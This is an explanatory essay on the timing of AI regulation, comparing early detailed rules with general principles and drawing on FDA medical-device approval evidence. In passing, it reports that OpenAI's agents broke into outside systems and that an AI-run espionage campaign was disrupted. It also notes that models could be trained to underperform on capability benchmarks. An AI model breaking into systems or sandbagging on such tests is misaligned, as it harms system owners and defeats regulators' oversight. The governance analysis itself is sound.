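Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, wrote his 2023 essay in reply to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. They had said that uncertainty about the best approach should not impede immediate action, and he answered, "But perhaps they should." He wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI, especially in high-risk fields such as medicine, and leave the training of models alone. He argued that a model by itself only turns numbers into other numbers and can do no harm until someone connects it to something. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never be misused, he reasoned, so a regulator who demands a safe model will in effect force developers to keep their models behind a restricted service.

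Howard thought the resulting concentration of power would be more dangerous than the misuse, because the few companies with full access to the best models could become more powerful than states, and other groups would try to steal what they couldn't build. He cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warned that licensing would leave everyone dependent on a handful of similar models with the same security weaknesses, and would encourage the companies to capture their regulator.

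He also said there was time to learn, relying partly on a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 percent. Later events have weakened that part of the essay most. The distinction between a model and its use has also become harder to maintain now that OpenAI's agents have broken into outside systems. But the concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on slow progress, and if anything it grows as models become more capable.

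A more detailed argument for waiting came out of the 2024 debate on SB 1047, a California bill about AI models that might cause catastrophic harm, on the order of $500 million in damage. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter, called the bill premature. If models proved dangerous, he argued, legislators could write a better law from the evidence, and the federal government would probably write it instead of one state. He thought that anyone who feared this would be too late had to believe three things at once:

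- Models will jump from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Those models will be uncontrolled, because a developer releases them openly or guards them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
- Governments will stand by while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the jump in capability the most believable of the three, since a slightly more skilled attacker may be able to reach a far more valuable target. He doubted the loss of control because closed developers can watch how people use their models, and he thought that even companies committed to open release would hold back a model they knew to be catastrophic. He found government indifference implausible after governments had responded so quickly and on such a large scale to the pandemic.

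The danger depends on all three beliefs being true. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be one in eight. That is unlikely, as Ball said, but it is a high probability for a catastrophe. The beliefs may not be independent, because a sudden jump in capability gives both companies and governments less time to react.

Later events have supported some of Ball's expectations and undermined others. Evidence did change minds. Several states passed laws, though modest ones, and OpenAI came to support binding rules. But the break-ins by OpenAI's agents show that a closed developer can lose control of its own systems. And in September 2026, most of a year after Anthropic said it had disrupted an AI-run espionage campaign, OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory rules. Ball wrote that he would not necessarily be shocked if clear evidence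 of catastrophic risk came soon, and that legislators should act on it if it did. A reader who accepts his 2024 reasoning could therefore favour a law now.

Leicht's *A Moving Target* (July 2025) gave a different reason for delay. Leicht doubted that anyone could say what a comprehensive AI law should regulate. The EU first aimed its AI Act at particular applications, but when powerful general-purpose models appeared, legislators hurriedly added duties for them, with a threshold based on training computation. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, which training computation doesn't measure, and officials had to adjust again through a code of practice. Leicht thought SB 1047's thresholds would have had the same problem.

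Leicht looked for early signs of what would come next and found none that he trusted. Regulators can see who owns the advanced chips, but the same chips can run many kinds of system. AI's effects on jobs, growth or safety are a more reliable guide, but a new method can raise capability so abruptly that the effects appear too late to inform a rule. Leicht advocates waiting, but he conceded its main weakness, which is that governments might know what deserves regulation only "once it's already too late".

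He also considered and rejected a law that would take effect only when models passed some test of capability. If an expert panel decides when the test has been met, developers can't predict the outcome. If the law sets a precise benchmark, they can train a model to do badly on it and escape the duties. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first. He did support transparency measures, such as reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and evaluation by outsiders. These would be useful under almost any technical approach and would help governments see which approach was winning. Casper and colleagues want much the same duties for similar reasons, although they began from the case for acting early.

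### When nobody has to submit a design

The main objection to applying this position to AI is that the law does not, by default, require anyone to submit a software design, so a government that postpones a rule may learn nothing until something goes wrong.

Some companies may agree to testing without a law. Hyperdimensional predicted in 2024 that the federal AI Safety Institute would test OpenAI's next generation of models before release, and that Meta might well agree to the same. A government can learn a good deal from such tests. But if it relies on voluntary testing, it can't refuse approval, attach conditions, or compel a company to take part, and the company that stays away may be the one most worth examining.

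An agency can also learn by enforcing existing law. Holyoak (2025), then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, wanted the agency to concentrate on stopping fraud and improving its understanding of the AI industry, without stretching its legal powers. But through enforcement, an agency sees only cases in which something may already have gone wrong, and companies often settle before anyone establishes the facts. The Madison River settlement, for example, expressly included no finding on whether the company had broken the law.

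Howard proposed requiring anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. The riskiest connections would also need safety checks and an audit in advance. This would give regulators real systems to study without restricting how models are trained. The rule would not cover a model that does damage through an ordinary computer.

The most complete solution is to require design reviews by law where none exist. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025) proposes letting American regulators require certification or licences for digital products before sale. Regulators could also run "policy sandboxes", experimental schemes of closer oversight with settings that officials can adjust as they learn. They could then revise their rules through a faster procedure than the current one.

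A law of this kind is itself a general rule written before the designs exist, so the designs-first position can't be applied in its pure form to AI. The law differs from a full set of early safety standards because legislators would decide who must submit to review and leave most of the technical requirements for later. They would still face Leicht's question of whether to examine models, finished systems or whole companies, and they would have to give the reviewer some grounds for refusal. Howard would reject the licensing part altogether. He thought a board that decides who may build the most powerful technology would become one of the most powerful bodies in the world, and that established companies would have strong reasons to capture it.

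## The case for general principles now and detailed rules later

A law that requires companies to submit designs for review must also state the grounds for refusing one. Advocates of the principles-first position would put those grounds into law at once as a broad aim, such as keeping risk acceptably low, and add detailed requirements after regulators have seen some designs. They hope to protect the public early without having to guess what the designs will look like.

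Several different arrangements set general principles now and leave detailed rules for later, and they can fail in different ways. The simplest is a broad safety goal that developers must show they have met.

### One requirement written two ways

Suppose a legislature worries that AI models could help people make biological weapons. It could write the requirement as a principle or as a detailed rule:

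- *Principle:* a developer must keep the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon acceptably low.
- *Detailed rule:* before release, a developer must put 200 listed questions to its model, which may give a usable answer to no more than two.

Under the principle, the developer can choose its own method. It might leave dangerous material out of the training data, add a filter, or sell only to laboratories it has checked. It can also switch to a better method without asking for an exemption. It has to write a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. But it can't tell in advance whether the regulator will share its idea of "acceptably low".

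The inspector reads the safety case and looks for weaknesses. She can object to a danger nobody had thought of when the legislature passed the law. To do this well, she needs to know nearly as much as the developer. A colleague might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. If the developer goes to court, her agency has to defend her reading of a phrase the law doesn't define.

The detailed rule makes both jobs easier. The developer can run the test and know whether its model passes, and the inspector can repeat it without much expertise. But the developer can train the model to refuse those 200 questions and leave it answering similar ones. Even an honest pass may be weak evidence of safety. A model that gives two usable answers in 200 fails 1 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent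 chance of getting at least one usable answer (1 − 0.99^100). Even an inspector who worked this out would have no grounds to refuse approval.

A legislature could instead set a numerical limit, for instance that releasing a model must add less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. This performance-based rule would define "acceptably low." Reactor designers can estimate comparable figures partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no such records, so a developer and an inspector could agree on the limit and still disagree about whether the model met it.

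### Choosing how specific to be

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat the choice as one of degree, to be made separately for each requirement. They suggest four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be at most:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do the companies' incentives match the regulator's aim?

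Four more questions help decide whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should write the detail: who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need updating, whose incentives fit the aim, and how well the higher bodies can oversee the lower ones. A legislature can set a broad aim in the statute and leave the detail to a body that can act faster. In the EU, for example, a company that follows a voluntary standard from an officially appointed body is legally presumed to comply with the law, which gives it much of the certainty of a detailed rule.

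For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, though they think some requirements could already be rules. Regulators and outside parties would watch closely how developers comply, governments would urgently build up their regulators, and the requirements would probably become more specific over time. This advice rests on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
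- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

The paper concedes that a reader who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules. Some of the assumptions are also in tension. If developers' incentives don't match the public interest, it is risky to let developers decide what a principle requires, and a regulator with limited expertise will struggle to catch those who abuse that freedom. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the oversight and the new staff. A government that adopted only the principles would have something close to self-regulation.

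Safety requirements sometimes become less detailed with experience. Schuett and colleagues recount that US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and which critics considered too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. AI regulators have a better reason to begin with principles than nuclear regulators had, because they start out knowing less than the companies. Nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology.

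*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) applies this approach to Britain. Its proposed law would require frontier developers to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on their models. A regulator with enforcement powers could adapt the rules as the technology changed. The law might initially cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with at least a tenth of the computation used to train the largest existing model.

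Anderljung, an author of both papers, also led the 2023 white paper that called for early safety standards, so the camps that favor starting with rules and starting with principles overlap. Britain had a particular reason to avoid detailed requirements because, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, its market is small enough for a company to abandon if the rules differ too much from what it already does. Ritchie and colleagues therefore recommend building on existing company practice and international commitments. This makes companies more likely to stay, but it also gives them a large say in what counts as tolerable.

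### A separate rule for each type of design

A regulator can also set principles for the whole class and then write a detailed rule for each type of design as it approaches use. For reactors, this could mean one rule for sodium-cooled plants and another for gas-cooled ones. The sodium rule could deal properly with sodium fires, and developers of other reactors wouldn't need exemptions from it.

Writing detailed rules later for each type of design works best when the types are few and distinct and new ones appear slowly. The regulator has to predict which types developers will build, or it may spend years on a rule that nobody uses. If it waits for a firm application, the first applicant has only the general principles to work from. A design that combines two types may not fit the rule for either.

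AI changes too fast for this approach to work well. The shift Leicht described, to models that compute for longer when answering, began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that practically every other frontier company had copied the method by July 2025. An agency that started writing a rule for such models when o1 appeared, and took two years, would have finished more than a year after the method became nearly universal.

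### Rules with a date for review

Another way to add detail later is to write a rule now and commit to revising it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use the term *planned adaptation* for programmes that do this and also take steps to produce the knowledge needed to revise the rule. An agency that must review a rule every three years but collects no reports from companies in the meantime will have little to base the review on.

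A *sunset clause* makes the commitment stronger, because the rule ends on a set date unless someone renews it. Officials have to defend an old requirement to keep it, and companies are reassured that a mistake won't last for ever. But a useful rule can lapse because legislators are busy or divided. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Each time a federal AI rule with a sunset clause came up for renewal, it would have to compete with other bills to be among the few that pass.

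Review dates also bring back demand uncertainty. A company that sells a model for a year can accept a rule that might change in five, but the owner of a power plant meant to run for decades can't unless the law lets existing plants keep the terms on which the regulator approved them. This protects investors, but corrections to the rule then apply only to new plants.

Legislators can make a law easier to revise by letting an agency set the parts that change fastest. California's SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill on catastrophic harm, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this threshold would have been obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run, excluding earlier research, had apparently cost less than $6 million, far below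 the bill's threshold. Changing the threshold would have required another bill, while an agency could have updated its own definition much sooner.

The legislature still has to decide which parts an agency may change. The EU's AI Act gives officials considerable power to amend its annexes and procedures, but it fixes the AI model as what it regulates. Winter and Bullock report that developers who modify an existing model often can't tell whether they have made a new one and taken on all the duties that come with it.

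### Duties that start when something happens

An *if-then commitment* is a duty set in advance that takes effect only if a stated condition occurs. Holden Karnofsky described such commitments for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would need. If a model gains that capability before the safeguards are ready, the developer delays its release or pauses its development until they are. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get such help.

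People who disagree about the future can still agree on the commitment, which is its attraction. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice make a weapon expects the duty to require little beyond testing, and someone who thinks it will do so next year gets a safeguard. Karnofsky wrote mainly about voluntary commitments that might later inform regulation. Several AI companies adopted such policies, and some have since loosened theirs. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators could use the same structure for binding rules.

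This approach then depends on the trigger, and Leicht's objections to benchmarks and expert panels apply to that too. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a duty triggered by a dangerous property gives developers a reason not to look for that property. The property may also emerge during training, when it is hardest to measure.

A legislature can reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring every frontier developer to test, whatever it expects to find, and making only the safeguards conditional on the results. Outside evaluators could run some of the tests. This combines an early rule about process with a later rule about substance.

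Timing is harder to fix. Suppose a company needs 18 months to secure its models against theft by a foreign government, and tests for dangerous capabilities every six months. If the duty to secure them starts only when a test finds one, the company may have had an inadequately protected model for up to two years by the time it finishes. It could avoid this by pausing development, at great expense. Otherwise the legislature has to forecast which warning sign will appear about two years before the danger, and if-then commitments were meant to make such forecasts unnecessary.

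Regulators could wait for an event, such as a serious accident or a confirmed attack, before writing detailed rules. An event is easier to recognize than a capability, but the rules will often come too late for the people the event harms. For a catastrophic risk, waiting defeats much of the purpose of having rules.

### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of defining which models are dangerous. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open what those companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

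They argue first that models are hard to measure. A law that sets a threshold for training computation must specify whether the total includes computation used to generate artificial training data and computation wasted on failed runs. If models come to learn continuously after release, it must also specify when training ends. Companies would have reason to choose whichever answers kept them under the threshold. Research spending is a simpler measure, and the list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

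Some dangers also lie outside any one model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm. It might own a highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker one that has it. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone. A duty on the company can cover its security, its hiring and all its models. It could require regular reports on any major new capability, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counted as new.

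Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with how American law treats banks and drugs. What a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous, so regulators approve the product. A failure inside a bank can make a sound financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the institution. A model on a company's servers resembles the bank's product, because staff update it and attackers probe it every day. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the model is more like the drug, since later supervision of the company can't make the copies safer.

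A company might split its research spending among subsidiaries to stay below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators can already treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. But like other exemptions for small developers, the threshold would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need their own rules. Company-based duties therefore suit dangers that appear first at the frontier, and how long they protect the public depends on how fast the necessary computation becomes cheaper.

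### Staff and information first

The most cautious version of the principles-first position postpones most of the principles too. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. They think AI might, within ten years, change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what form it will take. They also expect a government to need years to hire experts and set up secure ways of handling information. A government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late, or will panic and regulate badly.

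Their programme includes reports to government, public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, testing by public agencies and better security for model weights. They also want governments to pay more for technical staff, and think the stakes justify almost unlimited spending on all of this. They consider even Britain's AI Security Institute badly underfunded, though it receives about ten times as much money as its American equivalent.

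They claim that these measures would burden companies very little. They say a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of preparing the email, although companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic didn't object to the basic idea. A bigger worry for the strategy is that officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. An information power that rests on an executive order can disappear before the government learns much from it.

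The essay also doesn't say when preparation should end. It accepts that substantive rules may become necessary if severe risks appear, but gives no test for whether they have. Winter and Bullock observe that a company could probably have legally released a model with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to the public without warning. Better-informed officials might have foreseen the danger, but without legal power to stop the release, they could only have asked the company to wait.

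### Objections from both sides

Critics who want detailed rules first complain that principles do almost nothing to reduce uncertainty about what the regulator will demand. Suppose a developer can install a weak safeguard for $10 million or a strong one for $100 million, and thinks there is an even chance that the regulator will reject the weak one. Replacing it late would cost $150 million. The expected cost of starting with the weak safeguard is $10 million plus half of $150 million, or $85 million, so a company willing to gamble will choose it. A cautious company will pay for the strong one and may waste $90 million. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles can produce both too much and too little compliance, depending on a company's attitude to risk. Early guidance and informal meetings with the regulator can reduce the uncertainty, but a company with a large legal department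 will benefit more from them than a start-up.

The promised detail may also never come. The American standard for radiation doses stayed vague for decades. Ritchie and colleagues trace a more recent example in British AI policy. In 2016 a parliamentary committee wanted further study before regulation. The government promised in a 2021 strategy to consider rules that would apply across all sectors, and in a 2022 policy paper it gave existing regulators a set of principles and told them to prefer guidance. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models, but had not delivered them by July 2025. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

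Britain's experience shows how easily a government can put off writing detailed rules once it has issued general principles. Because those principles had little legal force, it doesn't show how a binding safety duty with its own regulator would have turned out. Companies and officials may also grow used to vague principles, as Cortez feared they would with agency threats.

Designs-first critics have the opposite worry, that a broad principle gives officials great power before they know how to use it. An agency that can reject any model whose risk it considers intolerable can in effect write detailed rules through its decisions, without the public comment that normally precedes a rule. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their programme because they worry that a government could use AI powers to entrench itself or punish opponents. But they rely on elected politicians to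 oversee the agencies, which is weak protection if those politicians are abusing the power.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator would adapt fast enough to write the detailed rules. He proposes that the government authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused with its models. Competition might produce better standards than a single agency would, but it might also draw developers to the body with the weakest requirements, so Ball includes safeguards against that. Winter and Bullock reply that a government office would still have to license and supervise these bodies, and would need expert staff.

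A legislature that wants principles now but worries about delay could set a deadline for the detailed rules and write a strict default rule that takes effect if the agency misses it. The agency and developers would then both have a reason to finish on time. But the legislature would have to write the default before seeing the designs, and if the agency missed the deadline, developers would be bound by the kind of early guess that the principles were meant to avoid.

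## Whether early rules make approval more predictable: a calculation and the medical device record

A rule written before the designs exist is partly a guess, but it can be worth writing if it saves enough people enough trouble. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard is Kaplow's term for a broad principle, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, whose content a court decides afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, because officials must work out the answer before anyone acts, while standards usually cost more to use, because drivers and courts must work it out each time.

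A rule is therefore worth writing when many similar cases will come up, because officials write it once and save work on every case. If only three cases ever come up, or if each differs from the last, they may as well decide each one separately. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a rule because they can easily find out what it requires. This is the rule-first argument that rules give developers a target.

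A design review works much like one of Kaplow's standards, since the regulator decides what safety requires only when it has a design to examine. The decision comes before the public uses the product, which is an advantage over a court case, but after the developer has spent years on the design.

### Ten designs, with and without a rule

This example compares these costs using invented figures, in millions of dollars. An agency expects ten designs, and a general rule would cost 40 to write. Each review costs the agency and the applicant a combined 12 without a rule and 6 with one. The rule has a chance *q* of not fitting a given design, and each misfit adds 15 in exemption requests, redesign and delay.

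If the agency writes the rule first, it saves 6 on each of ten reviews, or 60. It spends 40 on the rule, and misfits cost 150*q* on average. Compared with never writing a rule, the gain is

60 − 40 − 150*q* = 20 − 150*q*.

Now suppose the agency reviews two designs before it writes the rule, and learns enough from them to bring the chance of a misfit down to 0.05. Only eight reviews get cheaper, which saves 48. Misfits cost 8 × 15 × 0.05, or 6. The gain is

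48 − 40 − 6 = 2.

Writing the rule first is therefore better only if *q* is below 0.12, which means the agency would have to expect its rule to suit about nine designs in ten before seeing any of them.

The agency can also wait too long to write the rule. If it reviews five designs first, the rule makes only five later reviews cheaper and saves 30, which is less than it costs to write. The rule would have been worth writing after two designs, but after five it is worth writing only if more designs than that are on the way.

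A larger class of designs strengthens the case for having a rule, because the saving grows with the number of cases, but it is also a reason to get the rule right before issuing it. With 100 designs and the other figures unchanged, writing the rule first beats waiting for two designs only if *q* is below about 0.06. Waiting gives up the saving on only two of the 100 reviews, whereas a poorly fitting rule costs money again and again.

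The calculation so far understates the case for waiting because it assumes that the agency will write the rule whatever it learns. It therefore leaves out option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed option value in 1974 for choices that are hard to undo.

Suppose there is an even chance that the ten designs are much alike, and a rule would misfit 5 percent of them, or that they vary so much that any rule would misfit 30 percent. After two reviews, the agency knows which is true. If it has promised to write the rule anyway, it gains 2 in the first case and loses 28 in the second, an average loss of 13. If it can drop the rule, it gains 2 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average gain of 1, which is 14 better than if it had promised. An agency that wrote the rule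 at the start, with an average misfit chance of 17.5 percent, would expect to lose about 6.

This advantage would be smaller if the agency could easily amend a bad rule, because it would then lose little by writing one early. It would also be smaller if the first two designs were unusual, because the agency might draw the wrong lesson from them about the other eight.

### Harm during the wait

None of this includes harm to the public while the agency waits. That harm depends on whether the law allows the technology to be used in the meantime. It is probably small for a reactor but could be large for software that people use without any review.

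Let *H* be the harm that an early rule would have prevented during the wait. The gain from waiting is then 2 − *H*, and the early rule is better if *q* is below 0.12 + *H*/150. If *H* is 30, this limit on *q* rises from 0.12 to 0.32.

In that formula, a badly fitting rule protects people as well as one that fits. If the rule prevents harm only from the designs it fits, the early rule is better when *q* is below (18 + *H*)/(150 + *H*), which is a stricter condition.

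| Harm during the wait ($ million) | Limit on *q* if the early rule always prevents the harm | Limit on *q* if it does so only for designs it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 150 | No limit | 0.56 |

If the harm is large enough, almost any early rule that does some good is better than waiting. Much of the dispute over timing is therefore about the size of the harm, which is hard to estimate before the products exist. An agency with the power to review products during the wait could keep *H* small and keep learning from the designs, though it would have to do extra reviews.

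### The first device of each type

The best evidence on how much a published requirement speeds up approval comes from American medical devices. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) measured how long the FDA took to approve 847 devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. All were in Class III, the FDA's highest risk class, which includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. The agency sorts devices into narrow types, such as drug-coated stents or silicone breast implants, and the sample covered 249 of these.

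Stern compared the first device of each type, the pioneer, with the next one submitted after the pioneer's approval. She adjusted for the medical specialty, the year, whether the FDA had given the device priority, and how many approvals the company already had. Pioneers spent 34 percent longer under review, or 7.2 months longer. The journal version, *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern 2017), reports the same figures. She found no statistically reliable delay for devices that came second or later.

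Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Each successive drug for a given group of diseases took about 2 percent longer to approve. Drug companies have a good idea of what the FDA expects, because the agency normally asks for three phases of clinical trials and a standard set of documents. Device trials differ so much that the FDA has been unable to write one set of instructions useful to makers of both pacemakers and breast implants. The comparison suggests that clear requirements help the first product get approved faster, though the FDA may also hurry the first drug for a disease because patients have no alternative.

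Stern repeats a story that illustrates demand uncertainty. Acorn Cardiovascular had developed a device to shrink enlarged hearts, and in 2002 the company believed it was close to approval. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

Even the average delay matters to a company. At 7.2 months, it was about a sixth of the 3.8 years that a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. Stern estimated the cost of tying up capital during the delay at $6.7 million or more, over 7 percent of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. In the invented calculation, sparing the first developer a loss of 7 would raise the limit on *q* from 0.12 to about 0.17, but an early rule would have to remove the whole delay to do this.

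The delay may also deter small companies from going first. Among makers of heart devices, independent firms that were short of capital made up 7 to 17 percent of pioneers and 14 to 23 percent of followers, depending on how such firms were defined. The statistical evidence for a difference was weak, and under the broadest definition the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### What the FDA did not know

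A pioneer's review might take longer because the FDA doesn't understand the technology, or because it hasn't decided what evidence to ask for. An agency that already understands a technology could publish its criteria sooner, but one that doesn't has to learn about the technology before it can write good requirements.

Stern separated the two using a quirk in how the FDA classifies devices. The agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it placed some redesigned defibrillators in new product types, although it knew the technology well by then. If unfamiliar technology caused the delay, the first device in each of these new types should have had a fairly quick review.

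Stern grouped about 180 heart devices by function, such as stents, valves and defibrillators. Being first in a product type still added 5 to 7 months to approval time after she allowed for whether the technology was new, but being the first device with a given function had no detectable effect of its own. She concluded that the main problem was uncertainty about the content and format of applications.

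That supports writing rules first, but the test is weak on technological novelty because it used only eight functional groups, so very few devices were new in this sense. The margin of error on her estimate for novelty runs from roughly 12 months faster to 10 months slower. Her results therefore can't rule out a long delay for an unfamiliar technology, even though they show that paperwork can delay a familiar one.

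### Published criteria

The FDA sometimes publishes guidance that states how it will judge a type of device. Stern examined four such documents, covering nine types of high-risk heart device:

- drug-coated stents, in March 2008;
- catheters that destroy small areas of heart tissue, in August 2008;
- heart valves, in January 2010;
- other stents for blood vessels, in April 2010.

Average approval times fell by 3 to 7 months in all four groups. For drug-coated stents, the average fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Because later devices might have been approved faster anyway, Stern also matched devices covered by the guidance with similar ones that were not, accounting for their place in the queue and how long reviews of their type had been taking. In that comparison, approval took 6.1 months (about 41 percent) less after the guidance.

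The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only 64 applications belonged to the affected types, and companies submitted 15 of those after the guidance. The FDA also chose which types to cover, and may have picked those whose reviews were about to get easier. Stern's main sample stops in 2007 to avoid leaving out recent applications still waiting for a decision, but the guidance dates from 2008 to 2010. If some slow applications submitted after the guidance were still pending when she collected the data, the true fall in review times was smaller. Her data also cover only approved devices, and don't show whether faster reviews were equally good at catching dangerous ones.

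In every case, the guidance came after the FDA had approved several devices of the type. The FDA received the first application for a drug-coated stent in 2002. By the time it published its criteria six years later, it had received five applications and approved four. The study therefore supports writing requirements early in the history of a device type, once there are a few designs to learn from. It contains no example of criteria published before the first design, so it can't show that the FDA could have written useful ones for stents in 2001.

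Stern recommends publishing guidance earlier "whenever possible" and encouraging companies to work with the FDA on evaluation standards before they apply. The stent case makes earlier guidance seem reasonable, since an agency that has handled two or three applications may not need to wait for five. Guidance based on the pioneer's review comes too late to help the pioneer, which suffers most from the delay, but talks with the FDA before it applies might help.

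FDA guidance is also less formal than a regulation. A company that gets faster approval because it knows what the agency wants may not need a binding general rule. Even without guidance, the second device of a type did better than the first, as designs-first advocates would expect.

### Relaxing the requirements later

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied a later stage, when the FDA decides that a type of device needs less scrutiny and moves it to a lower risk class. A company normally has to provide clinical evidence that a Class III device is safe and effective. For a Class II device, it usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and must follow any special requirements for the type. For a Class I device, it generally only has to register its facility. In a survey that Rogers cites, approval cost an average of $75 million in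 Class III and $24 million in Class II.

A move from Class III to Class II is close to what designs-first advocates recommend, because the FDA examines devices individually for years and then replaces much of that examination with requirements for the whole type. Rogers found 12 device types that the agency had moved in this way on its own initiative, and also studied 56 that it had moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each with similar types that had stayed in their class and with types that the FDA moved later. In the decade before a move, patents and applications had followed similar trends in the moved types and the comparison types, so the later differences probably resulted from the move.

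After a device type moved from Class III to Class II, patents and new device applications rose by at least 140 percent. The number of companies applying to the FDA for the first time increased sevenfold, although from a base of only one such company per device type every ten years. Companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their applications by about 850 percent, and the most experienced by about 50 percent. This suggests that companies that have been through several reviews know things about the process that newcomers can't easily find out, which fits Stern's conclusion about unclear requirements.

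But the move made approval cheaper and easier as well as clearer, so Rogers can't say how much of the growth came from predictability and how much from dropping expensive trials. A regulator that wrote a clear but demanding rule might see far less growth.

The safety results were mixed. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, serious injuries and deaths showed no consistent change, though the preferred comparison suggested that hospitalizations may have risen. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent, even though companies no longer needed clearance to sell them.

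Rogers attributes this fall largely to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many Class II devices substantial protection against product liability claims, and companies lost this protection when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large companies, which had the most to lose in court. When the FDA relaxed requirements in 2015 for devices that already lacked this protection, safety didn't improve. A general rule can therefore weaken another safeguard if complying with it becomes a defence in court, and legislators who write an early rule need to decide whether to allow that defence.

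The effect of relaxing requirements also depended on how long the device type had been on the market. Rogers measured safety by the share of reported problems that were serious, and estimated that moving a device type from Class III to Class II worsened safety before about 30 years on the market and improved it after that. For moves from Class II to Class I, the change came at about 63 years. With newer device types, companies and regulators may still be learning how the device fails, and reviewers can find problems that a general requirement would miss.

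These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, and there were few cases of the more important move, out of Class III. The FDA also chose types that it considered relatively safe, so the findings may not apply to the types it didn't choose. All the chosen types were established technologies, so they are poor evidence about the first product of a new kind.

The age result is relevant to option value, which here means the value of waiting to learn more about a device's risks. In an earlier draft of *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) compared the costs and benefits of relaxing requirements but left out this value, arguing that it was probably small because injuries fell after deregulation. If relaxing requirements too soon makes young device types more dangerous, the value of waiting is considerable for those types.

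Estimates of the total benefit have also varied widely. A Cato Institute brief on a February 2023 draft put the possible benefits forgone at up to $55 billion a year across 2,500 types of Class II device. By November the figure was $132 billion, an estimated $53 million per type multiplied by the same 2,500. Both totals assume that types the FDA had not selected would respond like those it had.

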